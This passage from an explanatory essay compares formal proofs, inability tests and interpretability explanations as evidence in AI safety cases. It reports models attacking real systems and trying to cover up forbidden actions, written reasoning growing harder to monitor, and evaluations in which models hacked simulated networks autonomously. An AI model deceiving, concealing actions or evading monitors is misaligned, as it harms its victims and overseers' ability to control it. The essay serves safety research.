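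One proposal is to add two documents to the safety case. An Understanding Basis shows that the argument is logically sound, rests on evidence, agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't, and uses only simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker shows that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also say what they don't understand and whether it matters.

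Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They report that working on the documents led them to change the system and the safety case. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't tried them, so nobody knows whether the tests would distinguish understanding a case from memorizing it.

This standard would be hard to meet with a certificate alone. A manager could correctly report that a checker accepted a proof with 13,000 leaves, but still be unable to predict whether the ban would hold against a faster intruder. An unsat core would help with that prediction if it showed that the proof didn't use the limit on speed. The method also works for the assumption that a network computes with exact numbers. That assumption is false, but it is close enough to true when the proof's margin is much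 larger than any rounding error.

### How quickly inability claims expire

An inability argument works only while the model is too weak to do the harm, and in cybersecurity that period is ending. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, an evaluator who makes only three attempts will see three failures about a third of the time, and might conclude that the model can't do it.

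The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

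Thesis9 also stresses that the model's safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The head start makes the result harder to interpret. But an inability argument requires testing with the safeguards off, since the claim is that the model couldn't do the harm even without them.

OpenAI has said it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" for Astra. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A developer who can't rule this out has to base the safety case on a control or trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would have to move toward these arguments as models improved.

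The AI Security Institute also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. A developer who tests every six months and assumes that models trained between tests remain below a danger threshold needs a safety margin at least that large.

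The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case add that its argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to build. Situational awareness, for instance, makes a product more useful. The reviewers recommend that each case state which observations would invalidate it.

A certificate about a fixed network remains valid when other models improve, because it doesn't depend on the network being weak. If a decoder never outputs a certain token, a more capable model using that decoder won't output it either. But that model may find another way to cause the same harm, which the certificate doesn't rule out. Similarly, translation models that couldn't produce a word's stem could still spell the word from other tokens.

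### The case for proving what cannot happen

Most claims in a safety case are that something can never happen, such as "no user can get the model to reveal this file". A single exception makes such a claim false. Explaining the mechanism behind 99% of a model's behavior doesn't rule out an exception, because the harm may come from the remaining 1%. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis showed how a single extra attention head could cause this kind of rare failure.

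A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a gap in the explanation weakens the bound. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues work this way. Readers may not notice a similar gap in an ordinary explanation of what a model does.

The other main advantage is that an outsider can check a certificate without trusting the developer, who has commercial reasons to favor release. An outsider reviewing test results has to ask who chose the exercises, how hard the evaluators tried and which results they left out. If there is a certificate, the outsider can run the checker and spend their time on the specification and the other side-claims. Running the checker requires access to the weights, or a cryptographic substitute.

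The most ambitious program based on these advantages is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). It aims for AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" (quoted by Goemans and colleagues). The proposal combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

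For a warehouse robot, the world model might describe how motor commands move the robot and how fast people walk, and the specification might forbid the robot from touching anyone. The proof would then cover physical harm as well as numerical outputs. But it would hold only if the world model was accurate. If the world model capped people's speed at two meters per second, the proof wouldn't cover someone running across the floor.

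The main objection is that an engineer can probably describe a warehouse well enough, but nobody has a mathematical model of what a chatbot's users believe and do, which its effects depend on. For language models, Chaudhary and colleagues prefer to certify how often failures happen.

Supporters can reply that a proof doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. A company can verify the program that approves an agent's payments even if it can't verify the agent. Language models are also making formal software verification "feasible at a much larger scale", according to a headline on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. This helps with the software around a model, which often has a clear specification, but it does little for harms that nobody can define formally.

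### The case for explaining what does happen

A positive explanation can reveal a harm that nobody thought to ban. If an engineer bans leaking email addresses and proves that the model never does it, the proof won't show that the model also inserts flaws into the code it writes, but someone who studied how the model writes code might notice the flaws.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have helped investigate several incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and which features of the situation contributed. A certificate can't answer these questions, because a behavior that has already happened can't be proved impossible.

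Positive explanations also help with repairs. Adding a fourth unit, 3 · ReLU(x1 − 0.6), to the running example breaks the ban. A verifier would return one counterexample, and an engineer could block that input, but many nearby inputs also give banned outputs. Someone who knew what each unit does would see that the original three can never exceed 1, so the fourth must be responsible. Removing it restores the ban everywhere.

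Finally, a mechanism supports judgments about conditions that the proof doesn't cover, such as a wider range for x1 in the running example.

Defenders of proof reply that all this depends on the explanation being true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Several popular interpretability methods, including feature attribution and sparse autoencoders, can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

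Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. A certificate doesn't have this uncertainty, because if one proves that a network cannot produce a behavior, the result is true of that network, even if the network is random.

An explanation of what a model does could support the claim that the model never produces a given behavior, if the explanation covered the whole model. But the leading teams have turned to other goals. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work, and now prioritizes research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and announced it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

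One reason for the change at Anthropic is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they will do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore works on tools that monitor a model's internal activity, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be the main defense.

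Supporters of positive explanations can answer that nobody has either a complete mechanistic account of a large language model or a certificate that one can't produce a harmful response. A monitor that catches most harmful actions reduces the risk today, and a developer can include it in a control argument with an estimate of how much it misses. By contrast, a verifier that runs out of time adds no evidence to the safety case. Proofs can also succeed for reasons a person would call spurious, as Banerjee and colleagues found, and only examining the mechanism reveals this.

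The two approaches can also work together. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan from the Alignment Research Center:

1. Monitor a model's training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behavior from its weights.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on a stated range of inputs.
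4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

The plan is meant to work even if nobody has ever seen the model fail catastrophically. It uses an account of what the model has learned to support a claim about what the model will hardly ever do. The result would be an estimate, so a checker couldn't confirm it the way it would confirm a proof. The center still has to develop most of the tools it needs.

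In a safety case, the choice between a certificate and an explanation of how a component works depends mainly on whether someone can state the harm exactly. If they can, and the component is small enough to verify, the certificate is better evidence because it covers every allowed input and an outsider can check it. For a harm like deception, there is no adequate formula to prove, so the developer has to rely on tests, monitoring and whatever explanations of how the model works can reveal.

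### What has to be redone after a change

Developers change their systems often, and each kind of evidence stops applying after different changes:

| Change | Certificate about the network | Tests of inability | Positive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or storing the weights with fewer digits | Prove it again | Repeat | Check that the mechanism is still there |
| New tools or scaffolding | The proof still holds, but review the specification and coverage | Repeat with the tools | Still describes the network, but study what its outputs now cause |
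| New prompts inside the allowed region | Nothing | Add tests if the old ones didn't represent them | Check some of its predictions |
| New prompts outside the allowed region | Prove it for a larger region | Add tests | Check whether the mechanism still operates |

Fine-tuning usually affects the certificate most, though the engineer can sometimes reuse part of the work, as Li and Li did with unsat cores. They can also prove the ban for a whole range of weights in advance, and a positive explanation may show how. Suppose the first two units of the running example have adjustable weights a and b, neither of them negative:

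y = ReLU(a·x1) + ReLU(−b·x1) − ReLU(x2)

The two units are still never active together, so y can't exceed the larger of a and b. Outputs of 1.5 or more therefore remain impossible after any fine-tuning that changes only these two weights and keeps both at least 0 and below 1.5, and nobody would have to run the verifier again to confirm it.

Adding a tool doesn't change the model's weights, so a proof about the network remains correct, but the proof's specification may no longer be adequate. A command to delete files is only text in a chat window. Once the developer connects the model to a program that executes commands, the same text can destroy data, and the list of banned outputs may not include it. The tool also sends its results back to the model as new inputs, which may lie outside the region the proof covers. Tests of inability are affected more directly, because a model that failed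 an exercise without a tool may pass it with one.

A certificate has the clearest advantage on new prompts, as long as they are inside the allowed region. For the aircraft networks, a simple program could check before each run that the five inputs are within their limits and the file hash still matches, and alert the operator if either check failed. For language models, the region is usually much smaller. A bound from BEAVER covers one prompt at one temperature, so almost any message from a real user would need its own bound.
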